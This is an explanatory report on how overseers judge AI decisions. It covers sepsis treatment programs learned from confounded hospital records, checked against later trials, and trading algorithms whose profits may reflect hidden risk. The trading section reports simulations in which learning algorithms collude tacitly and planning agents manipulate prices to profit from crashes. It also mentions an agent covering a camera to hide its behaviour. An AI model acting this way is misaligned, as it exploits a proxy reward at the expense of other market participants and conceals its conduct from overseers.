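Like severity, a decision to stop fighting the disease can confound the records. In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) trained a program that consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors gave these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time on average, and much less often in the last 10 hours.

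The researchers do not conclude that the doctors were wrong. After talking to a doctor, families often choose to end aggressive treatment, but the training data did not include those decisions. If patients died after such a decision led doctors to stop vasopressors, a program may wrongly calculate that more of the drug would have saved them.

This pushes a program towards more treatment, whereas unrecorded severity usually pushes it towards less. So an overseer who knows that the records are confounded may still not know whether to expect too much treatment or too little. No statistical test can confirm that the records include every confounder. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) describes the usual assumption of no unmeasured confounding as likely false for the Boston sepsis data, because doctors probably used unrecorded information.

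Sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden influence would have to be to change the conclusion. In the three-patient example, A has a weight of 4 and C a weight of 2. Suppose each weight could be wrong by a factor of up to two because of hidden information about the patients. A's weight could then be as low as 2 and C's as high as 4, and the estimate would fall from 33 to −33, the same as the doctors' average. A hidden influence of that size could therefore account for the new policy's whole advantage.

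Estimates are less reliable for longer stays because the errors at each step multiply. If the ratio at each step is too high by a factor of 1.2, the weight after 13 steps is too high by a factor of almost 11.

Allowing for missing information can also reveal a difference that standard methods don't detect. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared always giving intravenous fluid with never giving it, using a score of organ failure where lower is better. The standard estimates were 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. A method that allows for actions missing from the records gave 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals that did not overlap. The second result clearly favors giving fluid, but it is reliable only if the method's assumptions about the missing actions are right.

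### OVISS: a more careful study

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the OVISS study, a more recent attempt to learn from records. Doctors treating septic shock usually start with norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. If blood pressure stays too low, they may add a second drug, vasopressin, but nobody knows the best time to add it.

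The study used records of 14,453 patients from 232 US hospitals who were already receiving norepinephrine. A program was trained on the records of 3,608 patients in California. For each hour, up to 120 hours after shock began, it decided only whether to start vasopressin. The researchers compared its advice with doctors' decisions for 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

| At the other hospitals | Doctors | Learned rule |
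|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours from start of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that time (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ failure score at that time | 9 | 7 |

The rule therefore recommended vasopressin for far more patients, and earlier in their illness. Under weighted importance sampling, it scored 31 points higher than the doctors, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 52. Among 628 California patients not used in training, the difference was 15 points, but the interval ran from −48 to 129.

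The researchers also checked deaths directly, comparing hours in which doctors acted as the rule advised with hours in which they did not, and adjusting for recorded differences between patients. The odds of death were 19% lower when doctors followed the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If that ratio applied to whole hospital stays, mortality would fall from about 41% to 36%. That would be a large benefit, but much smaller than the one estimated for the AI Clinician.

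The study reported an E-value of 1.46. An E-value is the smallest strength that an unmeasured confounder would need, in its links to both treatment and outcome, to explain away the result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it equals

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

When an outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. Here that is 0.9, which inverts to 1.11, and the formula then gives 1.46. So a hidden factor could explain the result if it made patients 1.46 times as likely to receive the advised care and reduced their risk of death by the same factor. A factor of only about 1.27 would be enough to bring the end of the confidence interval to "no effect". The records didn't include the source of infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly matter that much.

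The researchers also ran two negative-control tests, which look for effects that should not exist. In the first, they checked whether following the rule was linked to dying in an odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hour. The odds ratio was 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44). In the second, they replaced the learned rule with an arbitrary one that starts vasopressin two hours after shock begins. The odds ratio for death was 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30), so following an arbitrary rule did not appear to save lives.

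These tests make some errors less likely, such as a mistake in the analysis that would make every rule look good, but they cannot rule out confounding by severity. The first test would miss it because sicker patients, though more likely to die, are no more likely to die in odd hours than in even ones. The second would miss a hidden factor that made doctors more likely to follow the learned rule but not the arbitrary one.

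The result also depended on design choices. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 changed the odds ratio to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11), and the results were not statistically significant with two-hour steps or a different weighting of the rewards. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal on a critical-care website, calls the reward values seemingly arbitrary. The program lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for each hour of survival, plus points for improvements such as lower organ failure scores. Without the points for improvements, a patient who moved to an ordinary ward after 24 hours scored 24, the same as one who died in intensive care after 44.

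The only treatment the OVISS program could recommend was vasopressin, and this may also have influenced its advice. Gottesman and colleagues trained a program that could decide only when to put patients on a ventilator, and it did so much more often than doctors. When they let it choose fluids and vasopressors as well, the overuse disappeared. The original program had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only care it could choose. Similarly, OVISS's advice to start vasopressin for 87% of patients might partly mean that these patients needed more treatment of some kind.

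Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that confounding may have affected their results and call for randomized trials before doctors use the rule. The Bottom Line also favours testing such a program in practice, with a person checking its decisions for danger, though preferably after updating it with newer methods.

### When the reward itself is confounded

In Rhee's study of 44,894 Korean stroke patients, a learned policy seemed to beat the doctors' by 0.0101 points (p = 0.0002, E-value = 18.37). Rhee then showed that the benefit largely disappeared when the reward was changed, so even a larger E-value would not have settled whether the policy or the doctors were right.

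The original reward depended mainly on disability three months after the stroke, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). That outcome reflects how severe the stroke was as well as how well the treatment worked. Rhee therefore trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from information recorded before treatment, and rewarded the difference between the predicted and actual results. If the model predicted 4 and the patient ended at 3, the treatment got credit for one level of improvement. If a patient with a mild stroke was expected to reach 1 and did, the treatment got no credit.

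Rhee corrected the penalty for early deterioration in the same way, and the estimated benefit fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). In an analysis of disability after one year, the apparent benefit similarly fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

The E-value did not reveal this problem because it concerns factors missing from the data, whereas severity was in the data and also built into the reward. Rhee's correction may remove about a quarter of any real benefit, but that is too little to explain the whole fall. The E-value of 18.37 is not directly comparable with the 1.46 in OVISS, because Rhee's approximation gives higher values for more precise estimates, even if the benefit is no larger.

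The same problem could affect the 31-point advantage in OVISS, since its reward includes survival, blood pressure and organ failure, which all depend partly on how ill the patient was at the start. The odds ratio for death is less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers adjusted that comparison for recorded severity.

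## Did later tests and trials support the AI Clinician's advice?

After the AI Clinician's launch, the research centre behind it announced that the next step was to trial it in UK hospitals (Imperial BRC, 2018). Eight years later, no published trial appears to have compared patients treated with and without its advice. The evidence since then is less direct. The developers checked how often the program would have made plainly dangerous decisions. Other researchers ran randomized trials of giving less fluid and starting vasopressors earlier, which is broadly how the program's advice differed from doctors' decisions.

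### Four hazardous decisions

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues brought the developers together with safety engineers. They used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazardous decisions, each giving too much or too little fluid or vasopressor. They then counted how often doctors had made them at 984,269 points in the Boston records.

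| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Times doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with mean pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| Maximum vasopressor, with mean pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid, with low mean pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| Maximum fluid, with normal pressure and much excess fluid already | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

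Festor and colleagues report 21,489 hazardous decisions by doctors, or 2.2% of all decision points. (The rows add up to 1,000 more, perhaps because some decisions fit two descriptions.) The AI Clinician would have made 20,079, about 7% fewer. It would have made fewer than the doctors in three of the four situations. In the fourth, withholding fluid when both pressures were low, the difference was not statistically significant. The significance test treated every decision as independent, although many came from the same patient, so it overstates how certain the differences are.

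The researchers then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a size they found by trial and error. If survival and death kept their original rewards of 100 and −100, each penalty would cancel out a gain of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival. The retrained program made 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors, and recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. But the researchers counted these decisions in the same records they had used for training, so the result doesn't show how the program would treat new patients.

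Even with such a large penalty, the program made 88% as many hazardous decisions as the doctors, possibly because its coarse patient states grouped people with very low pressure with others whose pressure was higher.

Surprisingly, doctors also left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time. Some of these decisions were probably mistakes, but others may have been reasonable. Doctors were more likely to leave low pressure alone in patients with milder organ failure and lower lactate, perhaps because those patients seemed fairly well. The records also included some dying patients whom the researchers had tried to exclude. High pressure can be intentional, since doctors sometimes raise blood pressure after a type of bleeding around the brain.

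Festor and colleagues did not check whether patients did worse after the decisions they labelled hazardous. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a later simulation study with doctors, acknowledges that such labels can be disputed because sepsis resuscitation has no ground truth.

The researchers estimated each policy's overall value from the records and concluded that the penalties had made the program safer without much loss of performance. The estimates were 99.5 for the original program, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. On the original scale, a score of 0 would mean that about half of the doctors' patients died, but about 19% of patients in the original Boston data died. The estimates are therefore poor evidence about survival under any of the three policies.

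### How far this answers Jeter and colleagues

Jeter and colleagues' re-creation of the AI Clinician had left one patient's low blood pressure untreated. Festor and colleagues tested the original program and found that it left very low pressure untreated less often than doctors did, across a range of definitions. This is good evidence that, overall, the AI Clinician was no more likely than doctors to leave very low pressure untreated, though it would still have done so for many patients.

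Jeter and colleagues also worried about giving vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure was already normal, and the safety check does little to address this. It classes a vasopressor as hazardous only when the dose is the maximum and the pressure is above 95, so a moderate dose at a pressure of 80 would pass. The fluid limit is also high, at 240 millilitres per hour. The program recommended 848 millilitres over four hours for the patient recovering from heart surgery, while her doctors were removing fluid. That is 212 millilitres per hour, which is under the limit.

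By retraining the program, Festor and colleagues partly accepted the critics' point about the reward. They write that a model has to be "explicitly taught" to avoid obviously dangerous decisions, and they did this by adding penalties linked to blood pressure. The drawback is that the penalties build the experts' view of these situations into the program. If one of the four decisions were harmless for some patients, the penalty would make the program less likely to discover it.

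### Trials of less fluid and earlier vasopressors

In a randomized trial, unlike in the hospital records, chance decides which treatment a patient gets, so the groups should be about equally ill at the start.

Three large trials have compared less fluid with more fluid in patients with sepsis. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises medical trials, presents their results together.

| Trial | Patients | Deaths with less fluid | Deaths with more fluid |
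|---|---|---|---|
| CLASSIC (2022) | In intensive care, after initial treatment | 42.3% | 42.1% |
| CLOVERS (2023) | In emergency departments, with low blood pressure | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| ARISE FLUIDS (2026) | In emergency departments, with early septic shock | 16.4% | 14.4% |

The figures cover the first 90 days, but CLOVERS counted only deaths before patients went home. CLOVERS enrolled 1,563 patients at 60 US centres and prioritized vasopressors in the group that received less fluid. The trial stopped early because it was unlikely to show a benefit.

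The ARISE FLUIDS trial came closest to testing the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomized 1,000 patients at 51 hospitals, nearly all in Australia and New Zealand, and analysed 963. All the patients had low blood pressure despite receiving at least a litre of fluid. In one group, doctors stopped giving extra fluid and started a vasopressor at once, with small amounts of fluid later if necessary. In the other, they first gave as much as another litre of fluid, then added vasopressors if needed. Doctors followed the assigned plan for 6 to 24 hours.

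The main outcome was how many of the first 90 days a patient spent alive and out of hospital, and patients who died scored 0. The median was 76 days in both groups, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −2.7 to 2.7 days.

Fewer patients in the early vasopressor group had pulmonary oedema, or fluid in the lungs (0.6% compared with 5.0%). This fits the argument for giving less fluid, but Peake and colleagues warn that doctors knew which treatment each patient had received and may have reported the problem more readily after giving more fluid. More patients in the early vasopressor group were also admitted to intensive care (76.5% compared with 67.8%).

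The relative risk of death with early vasopressors was 1.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.54. Since mortality in the other group was 14.4%, that interval corresponds to mortality of about 12% to 22% with early vasopressors. The trial is therefore compatible with a small benefit or a substantial harm, but not with anything like the reduction of nearly two-thirds that the AI Clinician's estimated value implied. Earlier trials support the same conclusion. Critical Care Reviews cites a 2023 analysis of 13 trials, in which the most reliable trials gave a relative risk of 0.99 for less fluid, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.10.

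These results are evidence against a large average benefit from giving less fluid and starting vasopressors earlier. They don't show that the AI Clinician's advice is harmful, since the extra deaths in ARISE FLUIDS could easily be due to chance.

### The trials did not test the program's doses

The trials compared two general strategies, mostly during the first day of treatment, while the AI Clinician tailored its doses to each patient's condition. Its advice for a particular patient could also be the opposite of its average advice. *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of a 45-year-old woman. Seven hours into her treatment, the AI Clinician recommended about a third of the vasopressor that doctors gave and nearly twice the fluid.

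A program that chooses well for each patient could save lives even if neither strategy is better on average. Suppose half of patients do better with early vasopressors and half with more fluid, and each patient's risk of death is 8% with the right treatment and 36% with the wrong one. In a trial, 22% of patients would die under either strategy, but a program that always chose correctly would reduce mortality to 8%. The AI Clinician's original scores implied roughly these rates, 22% for the doctors and 8% for the AI Clinician.

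Differences that large would probably be visible in some groups of patients. Peake and colleagues found no clear difference in the effect by age, sex, lactate, severity of illness, earlier fluid or source of infection. But the confidence intervals were wide, and the researchers may not have examined the trait that matters. So the trials make the program's original estimate hard to believe, but tailoring doses could still have a smaller benefit.

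The two groups in ARISE FLUIDS also received fairly similar treatment. St Emlyn's' *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial* (2026), a commentary written with the head of a similar UK trial, points out that the groups differed by only about a litre of fluid and an hour in when they started vasopressors. Over two-thirds of the patients assigned to later vasopressors received them within a day. Patients had received a median of 1.5 litres of fluid before randomization, and doctors could choose among several vasopressors that act differently. A larger difference in treatment might have had a larger effect, whether helpful or harmful.

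The UK trial, EVIS, has not yet reported results. It compares norepinephrine from the start with the usual fluid-first treatment over 48 hours. NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde's *Justification for the EVIS Change to the Primary Outcome* (2024) gives planned end dates of November 30, 2026 for recruitment and February 2027 for follow-up. The trial originally aimed to detect a fall in deaths from 25% to 20%. DataLookout's *Early Vasopressors in Sepsis*, a copy of the trial's registry record, shows that its recruitment target has since fallen from 3,286 patients to about 1,000. EVIS now has the same main outcome as ARISE FLUIDS and, like it, could miss a modest effect on deaths.

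### A closer match for the vasopressin rule

One trial provides a more direct comparison for the OVISS rule on starting vasopressin. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reports the results of VASSPR, which compared early and late vasopressin in 3,959 adults with septic shock at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Over 28 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in survival or other measures of recovery. Slightly more patients in the early group had cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood.

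VASSPR began in February 2024, a year before Kalimouttou and colleagues published their rule, so it was not designed to test the rule. Still, a rule that starts vasopressin in 87% of patients, and earlier than doctors do, is close to a general policy of early vasopressin. The argument that the advice is tailored to each patient is therefore a less convincing defense here than it is for the AI Clinician. In the patient records, mortality was about 5 percentage points lower when treatment followed the rule. A trial of almost 4,000 patients would probably have detected a reduction that large if the two strategies differed enough in practice.

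Later tests and trials may not have supported the AI Clinician's advice. VASSPR compared recommendations to start vasopressin at a lower or higher threshold, but doctors may not always have followed them, and the early threshold may have differed from the point at which the rule would have acted. Even so, the trial strengthens the suspicion that unrecorded differences between patients explain part of the benefit seen in the records.

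### Studies at the bedside

Imperial College London planned two studies of the AI Clinician in working intensive care units. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a study in two NHS trusts that would begin in "shadow mode", with the program's recommendations hidden from the doctors on duty. The researchers could compare its advice with what doctors did, then show the recommendations to clinicians in a second stage. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists a planned enrolment of only 15.

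The next study, XP2 (registered as NCT05748301), was meant to run the program in real time beside patients in four intensive care units. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* gives a target of 64 participants, including both doctors and patients, and describes the study as preparation for a large randomized trial. XP2 was due to finish in June 2023, but another copy of the record, also titled *AI Clinician XP2*, shows no update since February 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown.

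The researchers do not appear to have published results from XP1 or XP2. This is not evidence that the program failed, and neither study was large enough to measure an effect on survival. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a 2026 review, finds that most AI models for intensive care also remain in development or validation.

Micocci and colleagues interviewed a small group of doctors and nurses at three London hospitals about the program. The participants preferred advice that matched their own views, and a junior doctor would follow it at night only if it seemed sensible and agreed with their own judgement. One nurse rejected its advice to give more fluid because the patient was passing little urine and might become overloaded. If doctors in a trial behaved this way, the program would seldom change treatment, and the trial would provide little evidence about the advice they rejected.

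A newer sepsis program shows why patient-by-patient advice needs its own test. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated the program on the records of 6,928 patients. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated that its policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' overall (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). Among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, they estimated that it scored 2.98 points lower, though the interval included zero (−6.24 to 1.38). The drop from simpler to more complex cases was statistically significant.

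Sivaraman and colleagues then gave six complex written cases to 228 critical care physicians. Those who saw the program's single recommended treatment made the best choice in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have made the best choice only 31.8% of the time. Many improved on poor advice by choosing a slightly different dose. But a panel of five sepsis experts decided which treatments were best, so if the program had found a better treatment that the panel had missed, it would have counted as a mistake.

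## When is a trading algorithm's unusual profit a sign of skill?

A trading algorithm makes or loses money every day, so its overseer gets results much sooner than a hospital testing a sepsis program. Profit is also close to what a trading firm wants. But the profit an algorithm has earned so far is only a proxy for what it will earn on average, and the two can differ for years. Profit can also come at the expense of everyone else in the market, so a trade that is good for the firm may be bad for the public.

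### Steady gains and rare losses

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio:

(average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns

The risk-free return is what a very safe investment pays. If a fund earns 12% a year on average, the risk-free return is 2%, and the fund's returns have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, its Sharpe ratio is (12 − 2) / 10 = 1. A strategy can raise this ratio by forecasting prices better, or by earning small, steady gains while risking a large loss that happens too rarely to appear in a short record.

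In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners to show how well the second method can work. The fund sells put options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. As with insurance, the buyer of a put option pays a premium, and the seller pays out if the index falls below a set level, here about 7% below where it stood at the sale. Lo calculated the fund's returns from real market prices between January 1992 and December 1999.

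| | Invented fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Total return over eight years | 2,721% | 367% |

This strategy requires no ability to predict prices. It did well partly because the index never fell by more than 8.9% in a month. In March 1992, for example, the fund had $12.4 million and sold 2,650 contracts for $530,000. The index held steady, so the fund kept the money. If the index had fallen 20% by the time the contracts expired in May, the fund would have owed about $13.5 million, more than it had.

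Lo calls selling such options a well-known trick among unscrupulous managers, but an algorithm could arrive at it without intent to deceive. If its reward were the Sharpe ratio over these eight years, selling puts would score almost twice as well as holding the index. The trade is not always bad. Insurers also sell protection against disasters, but they know the risk and hold reserves against it.

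Even an overseer who sees every trade can miss the danger. Lo's second invented fund sells no options and trades 500 securities. It buys more of a stock when its price falls and sells when it rises, which looks like bargain hunting. When one stock fell from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund increased its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. Together, these trades reproduce the gains and losses of selling a put option.

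A simpler trade shows how long the danger can stay hidden. Each month, a trader gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 150 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.51 a month (0.99 − 1.50). But about 70% of such traders (0.99³⁶) will get through three years without a loss. They will each have gained 36 with no variation, so their measured Sharpe ratio will be infinite. The other 30% will have lost about 143 each on average. Lo points out that few hedge-fund databases keep the histories of funds that have closed. If the losing traders shut down, an investor who consults a database without those histories will see only perfect records.

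Three clean years are therefore weak evidence of skill. If an overseer initially thinks a strategy is equally likely to be this trade or one that truly gains 1 every month, a clean three-year record raises the probability of the good strategy to only 59%.

Waiting for more data takes too long. Lo calculates that an investor would need 475 years of data to estimate the probability of an event that happens in 5% of years with a standard error of 1 percentage point. In the simpler trade, the average result would be zero if the loss came in 0.66% of months instead of 1%. By Lo's formula, separating those two rates by two standard errors would take about 290 years of monthly results. The overseer can learn more by working out what the strategy would lose in a crash, as in the March 1992 example.

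### The best of many backtests

A backtest applies a strategy to past prices to see how it would have performed. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) notes that analysts can now backtest millions or even billions of strategies. If they keep the one with the best result, the optimizer's curse makes that strategy look better than it is.

For a strategy with no skill, the measured annual Sharpe ratio varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√(years of data), or 0.45 for five years. The highest of 100 independent results averages about 2.5 standard errors above zero, so the best of 100 skill-less strategies will have an average Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 over five years. This is higher than the S&P 500's in Lo's table. Lo finds that with only one year of data, the best of 30 skill-less funds has an average Sharpe ratio of 2.04.

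The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for this selection by comparing the best strategy with the best result that luck alone would produce:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²) )

SR is the strategy's measured Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of periods, and SR₀ is the highest Sharpe ratio we would expect to see if none of the strategies tried had any skill. Skewness (skew) is negative when the most extreme returns are mostly losses, and kurtosis (kurt) is high when extreme returns are common. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a confidence level between 0 and 1.

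If a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 60 months (0.43 a month) is the only one anyone tried, and its returns are normally distributed, SR₀ is zero and the confidence that it has some skill is 99.9%. If it is the best of 100, SR₀ is about 0.33 a month and the confidence falls to 78%. The record is the same in both cases, so an overseer has to know how many strategies the firm tried. Harvey (2013) describes a similar correction, which reduces the reported Sharpe ratio by a "haircut" and sets a minimum profit that a strategy must earn to count as significant.

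The number of independent attempts can be hard to establish. Many of the strategies an optimizer tries are slight variations on one another, so 1,000 attempts may amount to far fewer independent ones. Researchers may also forget or conceal failed attempts.

The correction is also much better at detecting luck than hidden losses, because it takes skewness and kurtosis from the same record. Lo's 96 monthly returns pass easily, with a confidence of about 99% even when the fund is treated as the best of 100 attempts. The returns even have slightly positive skewness, because the fund gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the two months after its worst losses. The fund's high average return over those years was indeed unlikely to be luck, but the statistic contains no information about a crash that has not happened yet.

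### Algorithms that learn not to compete

An algorithm can also earn unusual profits that are neither lucky nor likely to vanish in a crash. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which learning algorithms came to trade as if they were colluding.

In the simulation, several speculators know more than others about what an asset is worth. They trade repeatedly in a market with noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's worth. The price depends on everyone's orders, so a speculator who buys a lot pushes the price up and earns less on each share.

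Each speculator is a Q-learning program that starts with no knowledge of the market. Goldstein (2026) explains in a presentation of the research that the program keeps a table of the estimated payoff of each action in each situation. After every trade, it blends the new result into the old estimate. It sometimes takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes experiments.

A simplified example shows why the speculators gain by holding back. Two of them know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1.

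| First trader buys | Second trader buys | Price rises by | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,333 | 3,333 | $6.67 | $11,111 | $11,111 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | $5.00 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| 3,750 | 2,500 | $6.25 | $14,063 | $9,375 |

The first row is the competitive result, in which neither trader can gain by changing its own order. Both earn more if they buy only 2,500 shares, but then each can earn even more by buying extra, as the first trader does in the last row. Economists would therefore expect the traders to start buying more unless something sustains their restraint, and Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms that can sustain it.

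When the market has little noise, the algorithms learn price-trigger strategies. They trade cautiously as long as the price stays near the level that joint restraint would produce. If the price moves further, for example by rising $6.25 instead of $5, they trade aggressively, which lowers everyone's profit. The prospect of this response makes it unprofitable for any one algorithm to abandon restraint. These strategies also require a market with many investors who pay little attention to information about the asset's value.

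When there is a lot of noise, nobody can tell whether another speculator or a random order moved the price, so the threat does not work. The algorithms still hold back, because of a learning flaw that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. If an aggressive trade coincides with bad luck, the algorithm gives it a low estimate and stops choosing it, so it rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate. Estimates that are too high do get corrected, because the algorithm keeps choosing those actions. Goldstein calls the threat mechanism "artificial intelligence" and over-pruning "artificial stupidity".

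Both mechanisms gave the speculators higher profits than competition would. They also made the market less liquid (harder to trade in without moving the price) and prices less informative. In the example, joint restraint closes half of the $10 gap between price and value, compared with two-thirds under competition.

Over-pruning is an estimation error, but it raises profit when every algorithm makes it, so a firm that checked only whether its algorithm made money would find nothing wrong. In contrast, the ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes Q-learning algorithms that coordinated on withdrawing their money from an investment fund. This left them all worse off, and a firm would see that failure in its own results.

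Whether the restraint is an insight or an exploit therefore depends on whose goal the reward should represent. The firm's owners want profit, and the algorithm has found a real source of it. A regulator wants prices that reflect what assets are worth and markets where people can trade cheaply, but a reward based only on the firm's profit includes neither.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was none. The objection is reasonable, and it matters legally. Goldstein notes that detecting human collusion depends on finding communication or shared intent, so existing rules may not cover the algorithms' behaviour. But the choice of word doesn't change how much money people lose by trading at worse prices.

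These results come from simulations. Goldstein acknowledges that limited data make it hard to study such algorithms in real markets, so nobody knows how common this behaviour is among firms that use them.

### Profiting from market stress

The same research group has since studied algorithms that plan further ahead. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes speculators that buy together and push the price above what the asset is worth. This draws in positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has been rising. The speculators then sell together at a profit, and Goldstein reports that the price falls back as it would in a crash.

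An experienced trader who saw only the first stage would think the algorithms were overpaying. The strategy makes sense over a longer horizon, like the block-pushing agent's detour to cover the camera. But here the firm would receive a real long-run profit, so the delay conceals harm to other investors instead of a loss to the firm.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) similarly warns that trading models might learn that market stress increases their opportunities for profit, and then act to make stress more likely. They might also learn to collude or manipulate prices without their managers intending or knowing it. The report presents these as risks of more autonomous models, which did not yet seem to be in wide use.

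Later statements from the Bank are more urgent but don't identify a case in which this has happened. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warns that the objectives of AI agents might drift from their original goals or from public policy. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in November 2026 that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published two weeks after Hall's warning, adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control individual agents and their interactions.

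Breeden raises two possible remedies. Regulators could require controls that limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models cause a collapse, and developers might add public policy goals to what the agents optimize. The second remedy would treat the problem as a misspecified reward, but someone would have to choose a measure of market stability, and that measure would be another proxy.

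In a small simulation in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Zheng (2026) used hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies to train three types of agent with different rewards. One type exploited price differences, one manipulated the market and one followed the crowd. The manipulator had the fewest episodes of stress, but its episodes lasted longest. A regulator who penalized agents only for the number of episodes would have rated the manipulator the safest of the three.

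### How firms treat signals they cannot explain

An algorithm may find a pattern that predicts prices even though nobody at the firm knows why. The firm must then decide, as an overseer would, whether to trust the pattern, and it risks its own money if it does. Lo notes that fund managers guard their strategies so that rivals cannot copy them. No trading firm appears to have published the statistical threshold it applies to such patterns or how much it stakes on them, so the public evidence is indirect.

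The Bank of England talked to people in the market and reported in 2025 that high-frequency trading firms and some hedge funds were using neural networks, but mostly inside rules-based systems with human involvement. For instance, a network might predict a price while separate layers of the system manage risk. No technique generally outperformed the others, including older ones, so the firms may have had little reason to give up models they understood.

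The Bank also explained why firms might hesitate to let a neural network trade freely. The network can behave unexpectedly when market conditions differ from those in its training data, and risk managers may not understand why it has taken a position. The firm then cannot easily tell whether a sudden loss is bad luck or a sign that the pattern the network relied on has disappeared.

Practice seems to have changed only gradually since then. Breeden said in June 2026 that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. In November, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that human traders expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of an agent going rogue. The traders have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is consistent with the Bank's account.

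Hall has argued for a stricter rule than a statistical threshold. In a 2024 speech reported in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep*, he said that managers need more than a simplified understanding of how their trading algorithms behave. In his view, if a manager chooses a complex model over a simpler one and the difference between them causes harm, the manager is responsible for that difference. He also called for internal stop limits, human oversight and a kill switch. The speech gives one regulator's personal views and is not evidence of what firms do.

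Statistical thresholds and small stakes would protect a firm from different mistakes. A stricter threshold, such as a high deflated Sharpe ratio, rejects more signals that arose by chance, while a smaller stake limits the damage from a rare loss that no threshold can detect. In the simpler trade, a firm that bets a tenth as much loses 15 instead of 150 in the bad month. But it will still wait just over eight years on average for that month, so betting less doesn't reveal the mistake any sooner.

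Spreading small stakes across many unexplained signals also offers less protection than a firm would estimate from past data. Lo describes two funds whose returns are unrelated except during a rare event, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, that affects both. If the event's shock has ten times the variance of each fund's ordinary returns, the funds' overall correlation is only about 0.01, but it rises to about 0.91 during the event. A firm could therefore hold hundreds of strategies that seem independent and lose money on most of them at once.

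### Why the verdict takes longer than in Go

An overseer can check a trading algorithm's strange decisions more easily than a medical system's, but less easily than a Go program's. A trading algorithm can act on its own choices and record the results, which the AI Clinician never could. It may make more trades in a day than AlphaGo played games against other programs. But a win in Go is final, while a profitable trade may be part of a strategy whose main loss is still to come. Thousands of profitable trades in a calm market don't show whether that loss is coming, just as KataGo's many wins in ordinary positions didn't show its weakness with large rings of stones.

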